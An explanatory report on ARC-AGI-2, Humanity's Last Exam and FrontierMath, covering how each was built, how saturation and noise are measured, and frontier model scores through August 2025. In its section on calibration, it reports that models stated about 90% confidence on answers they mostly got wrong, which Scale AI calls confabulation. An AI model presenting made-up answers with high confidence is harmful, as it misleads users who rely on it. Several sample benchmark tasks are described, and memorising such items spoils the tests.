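# Hard benchmarks that 2025 frontier AI models still failed

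## What are these three benchmarks, and why were they built?

ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are tests of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Their makers announced them between November 2024 and March 2025, when the best models already scored above 90% on some of the most popular older tests. The same models scored close to zero, or far below human experts, on the new ones. By the summer of 2025, people were citing those scores in a public argument over whether AI progress had stalled.

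A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models.

### How a benchmark works, and how it wears out

To score a model on a benchmark, a tester usually gives it every question, checks each answer against a key and reports the share it got right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a typical example, known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. In one law question, a salesman ignores a sign warning off trespassers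 and a buried explosive injures him. The model has to pick which of four answers correctly states whether he can recover damages.

Guessing at random gives 25% on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, got 43.9%. People without special training, hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues made a rough estimate of 89.8% for experts, using the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they had that figure and an educated guess where they didn't.

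Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because models had quickly mastered earlier benchmarks. Models passed human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU's breadth to keep it useful for longer, and it did for some years. But the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in their paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that frontier models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by the time of that exam. That leaves little room for higher scores. Researchers who checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand in 2024 estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model would lose marks.

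When every model scores close to 100% on a test, a better model has little room to score higher. Suppose one model scores 90% on 200 questions and a much stronger one scores 92%, a difference of four questions. A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Combining the standard errors of these two scores gives about 2.9 percentage points for the difference between them. The two-point gap could easily be luck, so the test can't show which model is stronger, or by how much.

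A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is across 60 widely used text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They then converted the result, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the leading models' scores get closer together. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

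The exact count depends on how noise is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in their noise estimate, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, not how high they are, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 3% would get a high value too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, and they note that a new kind of model can make such a test informative again.

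*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor, which works only within a certain range. A benchmark can distinguish between models only when they solve some of its tasks and fail others. Since models keep improving, a builder who wants a test to last will make it hard enough that current models solve only a few tasks. Even then, it may not last long. Models scored about 5% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, when it came out in 2021, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024, as Skuse recounts in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. High scores came even sooner on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems also released in 2021, with GPT-4 scoring 92% in 2023.

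The makers of the new tests wanted low first scores. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that existing models answered correctly, and it describes the resulting scores as low "partially by design".

### The three tests

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC tests and their prize contests, launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March. Each task is a visual puzzle. The test-taker sees usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the puzzles need no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. François Chollet introduced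 the first version in 2019. The foundation replaced it partly because brute-force search could solve many of its tasks, and partly because a preview of OpenAI's o3 model came close to saturating it in late 2024.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% are in mathematics. One task is to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Another is to give the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most of the questions require graduate-level training or knowledge of a very specific topic, and all the answers are short enough to mark automatically.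 The two organizations wanted to replace tests like MMLU with one that models would still often get wrong.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI, which has since commissioned even harder problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Professional mathematicians write the problems, and each answer is a definite mathematical object, often a whole number, that a program can check. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the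 relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

Nearly everyone, including most experts outside their own specialty, would fail HLE and the upper tiers of FrontierMath. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, as easy for humans and hard for AI, and other benchmarks as tests of "PhD++" skills. To support this claim, the foundation paid about 400 members of the public to try the puzzles and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between participants' success and their occupation or background in mathematics or programming.

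The average member of ARC-AGI-2's human panel scored 60% at launch, so the tasks are not easy for everyone. The 100% that ARC Prize lists for people means that at least one panel member could do each task. Even so, the tasks are within reach of ordinary people, whereas almost everyone would fail HLE. ARC Prize puts a lot of weight on AI failures at tasks that people can do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

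### How models take the tests

Many of the models discussed here are reasoning models. Developers train a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, to write out a long chain of working before answering, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately. The model produces this working one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which takes computing time, so the person running the test has to decide how much to allow.

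That decision is part of the harness, the software around the model in a test, which includes its prompt, tools, memory and limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a full example. The model receives a page of instructions along with the problem. It can think at length and run short Python programs, each for at most 30 seconds. Its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write on one problem, is 1,000,000 tokens, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or running out of tokens earns zero, even if the model was on the right track.

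How much the harness matters depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of one model with different prompts and settings on 198 graduate-level science questions. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software over many steps, switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

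Test makers also worry that public questions may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and that the model may then repeat answers it has seen. The usual defence is a held-out set of questions that the makers keep from developers. HLE has a private set alongside its 2,500 public questions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public test tasks, 120 "semi-private" tasks that outside companies may have seen when ARC Prize ran their models, and 120 that no outsider has seen. FrontierMath is a more awkward case because of its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems on which Epoch scored models in 2025, along with their solutions, and that Epoch holds back the other 20.

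A held-out set helps keep a benchmark's scores meaningful, but it won't necessarily keep the benchmark from saturating. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, but it is consistent with the fact that models can also get better at questions they have never seen.

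Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@N is the share that it solves at least once in N attempts, so it can only be equal or higher. When Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, each run solved six problems, or 13%. Together the runs solved eight different problems, for a pass@2 of 17%. ARC-AGI-2 uses pass@2 as its official measure because some of its puzzles can be interpreted in more than one way. Its human testers also had two attempts at each puzzle.

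OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and called it its smartest model yet in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), but many people were disappointed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that it was "not a giant leap forward" and noted that a rival model, Grok 4, had done better on ARC-AGI-2. People soon cited low scores on new tests as evidence that AI capability had stopped rising, or nearly stopped, which this report calls the plateau claim. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, in the newsletter Obsolete, was already disputing a "growing media consensus" in favor of that claim.

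## What did ARC-AGI-2 ask of models, and how did they score?

### The task format

People see an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as coloured squares, but the file is a list of numbers, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with three solved pairs. Each input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and each output is the same grid filled with that colour. The test input has an 8 in its bottom-right corner, so the correct answer is four 8s.

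Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker has to choose the answer's height and width and fill in every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, so random guessing scores almost nothing. Some tasks have more than one test input. The rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository of task files, allow two tries at each test input and count a task as solved only if the test-taker gets every test input right.

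One public task, b5ca7ac4, shows shapes with coloured outlines scattered over a grid. In the output, the shapes are stacked at the left and right sides, and the colour of each shape's outline determines which side it goes to. A test-taker has to work out both parts of this rule. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it used this puzzle as an example of a task that at least two people had solved and no frontier reasoning model had.

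Another public task, 1ae2feb7, only requires counting, though its rule takes a while to explain. The grid has a vertical red line down it, and Santilli, who keeps notes on the puzzles online, has written out the rule. For each row, the test-taker counts the squares of each colour to the left of the line. A colour with *n* squares then appears in every *n*th column to the right of the line, starting with the first. For example, if a row has three blue squares on the left, blue squares go in the first, fourth and seventh columns on the right, and so on. If a row has two colours, the test-taker draws the one farther from the line first, then the nearer one, which replaces it wherever they overlap.

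### Why ARC-AGI-1 needed a successor

The first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 800 public tasks and 100 private ones for contests. Ordinary language models did badly on it for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted. Chollet and colleagues point out that developers scaled up their base models by a factor of more than 10,000 over roughly the same period. Specialised systems did better, but their best score was only about 34% by early 2024.

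The benchmark's first contest, in 2020, exposed a weakness. The best entry scored 20%, but different entries solved different tasks, and together they solved 49% of the private tasks. Most of the successful entries used brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating or mirroring the grid, until one reproduces all the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the tasks might be solvable with computing power instead of the abstract reasoning they wanted to measure.

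Scores rose quickly in 2024. The prize-winning entry in that year's contest reached 53.5% using test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to each puzzle as it works on it, for example by searching through candidate solutions or training briefly on the puzzle's own examples.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks, at an estimated $200 per task. With more computing power it scored 88%, at an estimated $20,000 per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the first run sampled 6 attempts per task and the second sampled 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could do this kind of task, called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

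The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power available, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also told the foundation the preview's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes training tasks for this purpose, but it makes the preview's score harder to compare with those of models trained on fewer of the tasks.

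Chollet and colleagues had started work on a successor in late 2021, long before o3. They had other reasons besides brute force. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 had used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them to entrants. Entrants could learn a little from each score about which changes helped, and so gradually tune their programs to those tasks. The old test was also too easy to distinguish between the most able people, who could solve over 97% of it without much effort.

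### What makes the new tasks harder

For the new evaluation sets, ARC Prize dropped every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. The new puzzles tend to have larger grids with more objects in them. Reviewers also compared the tasks side by side and removed overlaps wherever they thought one program could solve both. The main change, though, was in how the rules fit together. Chollet and colleagues describe four features:

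- **Several rules at once.** Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In ARC-AGI-2, a solver often has to combine several rules that affect one another, as in the puzzle about cropping a picture, resizing its shapes and fitting them into holes.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on the one before. It is practically impossible to tell where the fifth object goes without placing the first four.
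- **Rules that change with context.** The stacking puzzle works this way, since the outline's colour changes what the solver should do with a shape.
- **Symbols defined within the task.** In task e3721c99, some coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes, and so on. The solver has to realise that the rectangles stand for something, and the meaning applies only in that puzzle.

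ARC Prize arrived at this list partly by studying where reasoning models went wrong. The models reliably found the rules when a task had only one or very few, applied to the whole grid. On puzzles with symbols, they looked for symmetry and noticed which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning. On puzzles where the rule depended on context, they tended to focus on surface patterns. ARC Prize illustrates each weakness with an example task but doesn't report how often each error occurred, so it's hard to know how much each contributed to the low scores.

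The designers targeted weaknesses in existing models, so the low first scores show that models had these weaknesses, but not how common such problems are in other work.

### How well people did

ARC Prize tested its candidate tasks on people in a conference room in San Diego, up to 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues recorded 407 participants, who made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs (a test pair is one test input with its correct output). Participants succeeded in 8,277 attempts, or 62%. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

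At least two people had to solve each task, and a person counted as solving it if they got at least one of its test pairs right. As a check, two more testers then completed every task in the evaluation sets. This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but the two-person rule is fairly easy to meet. Chollet and colleagues report that about nine or ten people tried each task on average. If nine people try a task that only one person in five can solve, there is about a 56% chance that at least two will succeed. So the benchmark may well contain puzzles that most people would fail.

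Chollet and colleagues put the easiest tasks in the 1,000-task public training set and divided the harder ones among the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between them. A model that scores much higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private one has therefore probably seen some of the public tasks before.

Several figures for human performance are in circulation, and they measure different things:

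| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average score of the human panel, as ARC Prize listed it at launch for the semi-private set |
| 62% | The share of all attempts at test pairs that succeeded, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later rejected |
| 66% | The share of attempted tasks that the average participant solved |
| 75% | The share of people who solved a test pair they attempted, averaged over the test pairs in the final benchmark |
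| 100% | The share of tasks that at least two people solved |

The 66% and the 75% come from the same paper. They differ partly because some tasks have several test pairs, and a person can solve one pair without solving the whole task. Also, one average gives equal weight to each person and the other to each test pair. ARC Prize gives the 66% as the average for the 120 public evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues don't limit the 75% to the evaluation sets, so it may include the easier training tasks.

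The 60% is probably the best figure to compare with AI models' scores, because ARC Prize listed it for the same set of tasks it uses to score the models. The 100% is the least suitable, because it combines the successes of many people, who each attempted only about 33 test pairs on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) does report individual scores for ARC-AGI-1, where two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks.

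Even the 60% depends on how the study counted attempts and paid participants. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds, so giving up after ten seconds counted as a failure. Participants had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each correct answer, which encouraged them to skip hard puzzles. They might have scored higher with more time and a reason to persist.

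ARC-AGI-2 is only roughly as easy for humans as ARC-AGI-1, although ARC Prize said at launch that it kept "the same relative ease for humans". In ARC Prize's own figures, people averaged 64.2% on the old test and 60% on the new one, though the two averages came from different groups. Chollet and colleagues also write that people could solve many of the old tasks almost instantly, whereas every new one takes some deliberate thought.

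### Scores from March to August 2025

ARC Prize reports a cost per task next to each score. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* states, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." ARC Prize reasons that a brute-force search with unlimited time and money could eventually solve any of the puzzles, so a score is weak evidence of intelligence unless its cost is also reported.

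The table below shows the main results on the semi-private set. The launch figures come from ARC Prize and from Johnivan's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (2025). The July and August figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Labels such as "high" and "medium" refer to how much reasoning the tester asked the model to do.

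| 2025 | Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| March | Claude 3.7 | Anthropic | 0.0% | $0.12 |
| March | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| March | R1 | DeepSeek | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| March | o1-pro | OpenAI | about 1% (estimate) | about $200 (estimate) |
| March | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| April | o4-mini (medium) | OpenAI | 2.4% | $0.23 |
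| April | o3 (medium) | OpenAI | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| June | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| June | o4-mini (high) | OpenAI | 6.1% | $0.86 |
| June | o3 (high) | OpenAI | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| June | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| July | Grok 4 | xAI | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| August | GPT-5 (high) | OpenAI | 9.9% | $0.73 |

The April scores for o3 and o4-mini are from Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize first reported 2.9% and 2.3%, along with the costs shown here. Its April runs of both models at the high setting mostly timed out, so the high-setting scores appear only in June.

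The table omits the preview version of o3 because ARC Prize had only a rough estimate for it. Based on the model's results on old tasks carried over into the new test, ARC Prize guessed that the cheaper setting would score about 4% and that the expensive one might reach 15 to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task.

Most of the differences in the upper half of the table mean very little. Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat scores below 5%, or six of the 120 tasks, as meaningful, because a model can get that far with crude shortcuts or patterns that happen to fit. In their experience, a consistent signal begins to appear only above that level. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but sampling error is also large at these scores. A score of 3% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so models scoring 1% and 3% could easily be equally good.

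The foundation's own results show how unreliable these scores were. It listed o3-mini (high) at 0.0% in March, but Chollet and colleagues' May table gives the same model 3.0%, level with the much more expensive o3 (medium). In that table, the winning program from the 2020 contest, written before reasoning models existed, scored 1.6%, ahead of o1-pro and Claude 3.7, which both scored 0.9%. The program probably didn't reason better than those models, since both beat it on ARC-AGI-1, where scores were much more spread out.

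Chance couldn't explain the gap between models and people, however, because a model with a true success rate anywhere near 60% would essentially never score 3% on 120 tasks. In the spring of 2025, the test could therefore show that every model was far below the average person, but not which model was best or whether a new one had improved slightly.

By June, four models had scored above 5%, but ARC Prize still described the test as "completely unsolved". It argued that the uniformly poor results strongly suggested that all the leading reasoning models shared the same limitations, and that AGI would need new ideas. Shared limitations are plausible, since models from several companies failed in similar ways. But the scores alone can't show whether overcoming those limitations would take new ideas or more of the methods developers were already using.

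Spending more per task didn't reliably raise scores either. OpenAI's o3-pro cost $7.55 per task, about nine times as much as o3 (high), and scored 4.9% against o3's 6.5%. The test is small enough that this difference could be chance, but o3-pro clearly had no large advantage.

Grok 4 then scored about 16% in July, almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4. GPT-5, released in August, scored 9.9%, well above OpenAI's earlier models but behind Grok 4, the comparison Marcus made. The gap of about six percentage points amounts to about seven of the 120 tasks. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so Grok 4's lead is suggestive but not conclusive. Because both models faced the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could give a firmer answer.

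GPT-5 was also much cheaper to run than Grok 4. Dividing the cost per task by the share of tasks solved gives about $7 per solved task for GPT-5 and $12 to $25 for Grok 4. The human panel cost $17 per task, mostly because of the attendance fee, and ARC Prize thought $2 to $5 was a more realistic figure. At $0.73 per task attempted, GPT-5 was cheaper than people, but it solved only about one task in ten.

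## How was Humanity's Last Exam made, and why did models start so low?

Humanity's Last Exam tested its questions on AI models and kept those that the models got wrong, which largely explains why models that did very well on MMLU scored below 10% on the new exam. ARC Prize instead chose puzzles that people had been able to solve in testing.

### From submission to final exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked experts to submit questions in September 2024, a few days after OpenAI previewed o1. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center and led the project, said o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks", as BusinessWorld reported in *AI experts ready ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ to stump powerful technology*. Hendrycks also advised Scale AI and xAI.

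The Center for AI Safety's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, strongly encouraged writers to be at least PhD students or to have five years' experience in a technical job. In trials, questions by undergraduates had tended to be too easy for the models. The Center suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. It also told writers to avoid trick questions and anything that a quick web search would answer.

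The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed earlier.

Writers submitted each question with its answer and a detailed solution. The answer was either a short exact response or one of at least five options. Before reviewers saw a question, the frontier models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 attempted it. If it had no images, o1-preview and o1-mini, which couldn't read images, attempted it too. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess.

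The table shows how many questions were left at each stage. The counts come from the preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the version later published in *Nature*, and Scale AI.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that went on to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates left after the first round of review | 6,000 |
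| First public release, January 2025 | 3,000 |
| Final public set, April 2025 | 2,500 |

The number of different questions was probably smaller than the 70,000 that news reports often give, because writers could change a question and try again. When a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged writers to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

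All the reviewers had graduate degrees, and they chose questions in their own fields to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers scored it against standard criteria and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers decided which of the best questions to include. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, which is one reason some wrong answer keys remained.

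The organisers kept revising the exam after its release. They ran a bug bounty until 21 March 2025, offering rewards for reports of serious errors. They also looked for questions that a model got right with a search engine and wrong without one. A person checked each of these and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that questions from a reserve pool replaced some of the removed ones, and that models scored about the same as before.

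### Two sample questions

One question quotes a verse from Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for every closed syllable, meaning one that ends in a consonant sound. The answer depends on pronunciation, so the question specifies the Tiberian tradition as recent scholars such as Geoffrey Khan have reconstructed it. They worked partly from medieval manuscripts that help show which letters readers pronounced as consonants. Answering the question requires knowledge of both Hebrew and a small, specialised body of research.

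A computer science question is about a random process on a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The process starts with the two ends of one line labelled 0 and 1. At each step, it picks one of the two labels at random and moves it to a random neighbour of the point holding the other label. The candidate has to choose which of five families of graphs always makes every possible position equally likely in the long run, wherever the process started. Someone with the right training can work this out with a short proof, without looking up any obscure facts.

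The two questions test different abilities, but each has one short answer. A language model, o3-mini, grades the exam by comparing each response with the answer key.

### What the filter did to the first scores

Adversarial filtering means building a test only from questions that current models get wrong. Suppose, for example, that experts submit 1,000 questions and current models answer 600 of them correctly. The organisers remove those 600 and keep the other 400. When the same models take the 400-question test, their scores reflect only lucky guesses and run-to-run variation. A model may guess a few multiple-choice answers correctly, or it may answer questions that it gets right on some runs but happened to fail during the check.

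Suppose one of the models gets 12 of the 400 remaining questions right in this way. It scores 3%, even though the models could answer 600 of the 1,000 questions the experts submitted. If they had answered 900, the organisers would have kept only 100, and the first score on those would still have been close to zero. The filter therefore guaranteed a low launch score for the models used in it, however able they were.

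When the exam came out, Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, said in the company's announcement that these models' few correct answers could be the result of randomness. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the same explanation and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. HLE's makers chose not to filter the questions again to remove these correct answers.

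Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam. If each had five options, a program that guessed at random on these and left the rest blank would score about 4.8%. (Some have more options, so the real figure is a little lower.) By comparison, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The organisers had removed most of the multiple-choice questions on which the models' preferred answer was right, so these scores don't show that the models were worse than random guessing at academic questions in general.

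The number of rejected attempts is probably a better guide to what the models of 2024 could do than their scores are. Fewer than one in five attempts got past the filter, even though experts were trying to write questions that models would fail. The guide is only rough, because one model's correct answer was usually enough to reject a question and writers could try again.

The filter explains why the models used in it scored close to zero, but the questions were also hard for other models because answering them required expert knowledge.

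### Scores up to August 2025

The filter didn't guarantee a low score for models that weren't used in it, so their results are more informative. This table gives the *Nature* paper's scores on the final set. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the calibration error, a measure of overconfidence that the next part explains.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score | Calibration error |
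|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% ± 0.6 | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% ± 0.8 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% ± 0.8 | 88% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% ± 1.1 | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | 7.8% ± 1.1 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% ± 1.6 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% ± 1.7 | 50% |

Some early reports give slightly higher launch scores because they used the first 3,000 questions. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, for example, lists GPT-4o at 3.3% and o1 at 9.1%.

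A model that wasn't used to filter the questions can score higher than one that was, simply because it answers different questions correctly. Suppose that, in the invented example, a new model can also answer 600 of the 1,000 questions, but only 550 of them are among the 600 that the organisers removed. It will get the other 50 right and score 12.5% on the remaining 400, while an old model of equal ability scores 3%.

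*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related problem in older language tests. In its experiments, automatically filtering questions based on one model's mistakes could make a test unfairly hard for other models built from the same pretrained model. On two of the tests, the strictest filtering also left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so close together that a few answers could change the ranking.

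This advantage seems to have been small on HLE. The filter used models from three companies, so it left fewer questions that a typical new model would happen to answer correctly. DeepSeek R1 is the best check because its developer had no model in the filter. It scored about the same as o1, though it was tested only on the text questions. Claude 4 Sonnet was also outside the filter and did no better, but its similarity to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was in the filter, may have lowered its score.

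Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored far higher than either of these models. GPT-5 answered about 630 of the 2,500 questions correctly, three times as many as o1. Lucky guesses can't explain a gap that large, and merely being different from the filter models probably can't either, so these scores are evidence that the newer models could do things the older ones couldn't. However, the developers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 could see the public questions before releasing their models, so the *Nature* paper lists those three separately.

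HLE's makers also sorted the answers of six reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by length to see whether models did better when they wrote more before answering. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. They concluded that a larger reasoning budget isn't always better. But a model may write more because a question is harder, so the fall doesn't show that longer reasoning made the answers worse. Testing that would require giving the same model the same questions with different limits on reasoning length.

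Unlike a student's exam, HLE has no pass mark based on what examiners decided a test-taker ought to know, and its difficulty depended partly on which models the organisers happened to use as a filter. Many readers still saw the scores as ordinary exam marks. When the *Nature* paper came out, Byford wrote in *AIs fail 'Humanity’s Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge* that the models had received "what can only be described as a fail mark".

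### How sure the models were of their wrong answers

A model taking the exam must also state its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To calculate it, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The tester then squares the gaps, averages them, giving larger groups more weight, and takes the square root.

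For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a stated confidence of 90% for 80 answers and 50% for the other 20, but only 5% of the answers in each group are right. The gaps are 85 and 45 percentage points, so the calibration error is √(0.8 × 85² + 0.2 × 45²), or about 79%.

The four main filter models had calibration errors of 83% to 89%. They answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly, so they must typically have reported about 90% confidence. Scale AI called this strong evidence of confabulation, meaning the models made up answers and presented them as fact.

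Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that scored 3% would mislead users if it gave its confidence as 90%, but a stated confidence of 3% would warn them not to rely on its answers. By August 2025, five models that scored between 18% and 22% on Scale AI's leaderboard had calibration errors ranging from 34% to 72%. GPT-5's accuracy was only about four points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its calibration error was 22 points lower.

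The filter also raises calibration error, though less directly than it lowers accuracy. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 invented questions. It is 90% sure on 600 and gets 540 right, and it is 15% sure on the other 400 and gets 60 right. The organisers then remove every question it got right. Of the 400 left, all of which it got wrong, it was 90% sure on 60 and 15% sure on 340. If it gives the same answers again, its calibration error is 37.5%, up from zero on the full set.

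That is still less than half the error of the real filter models, which suggests that most of their overconfidence was genuine. However, the example's numbers are invented, and the exam's makers haven't reported how confident the models were on the rejected questions, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

### What the makers expected, and what a high score would mean

Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, didn't expect the low scores to last, and wrote in the preprint that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported this more strongly, as a prediction that they would. In February, Fortune (2025) quoted a note by an outside commentator who went further, saying that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months".

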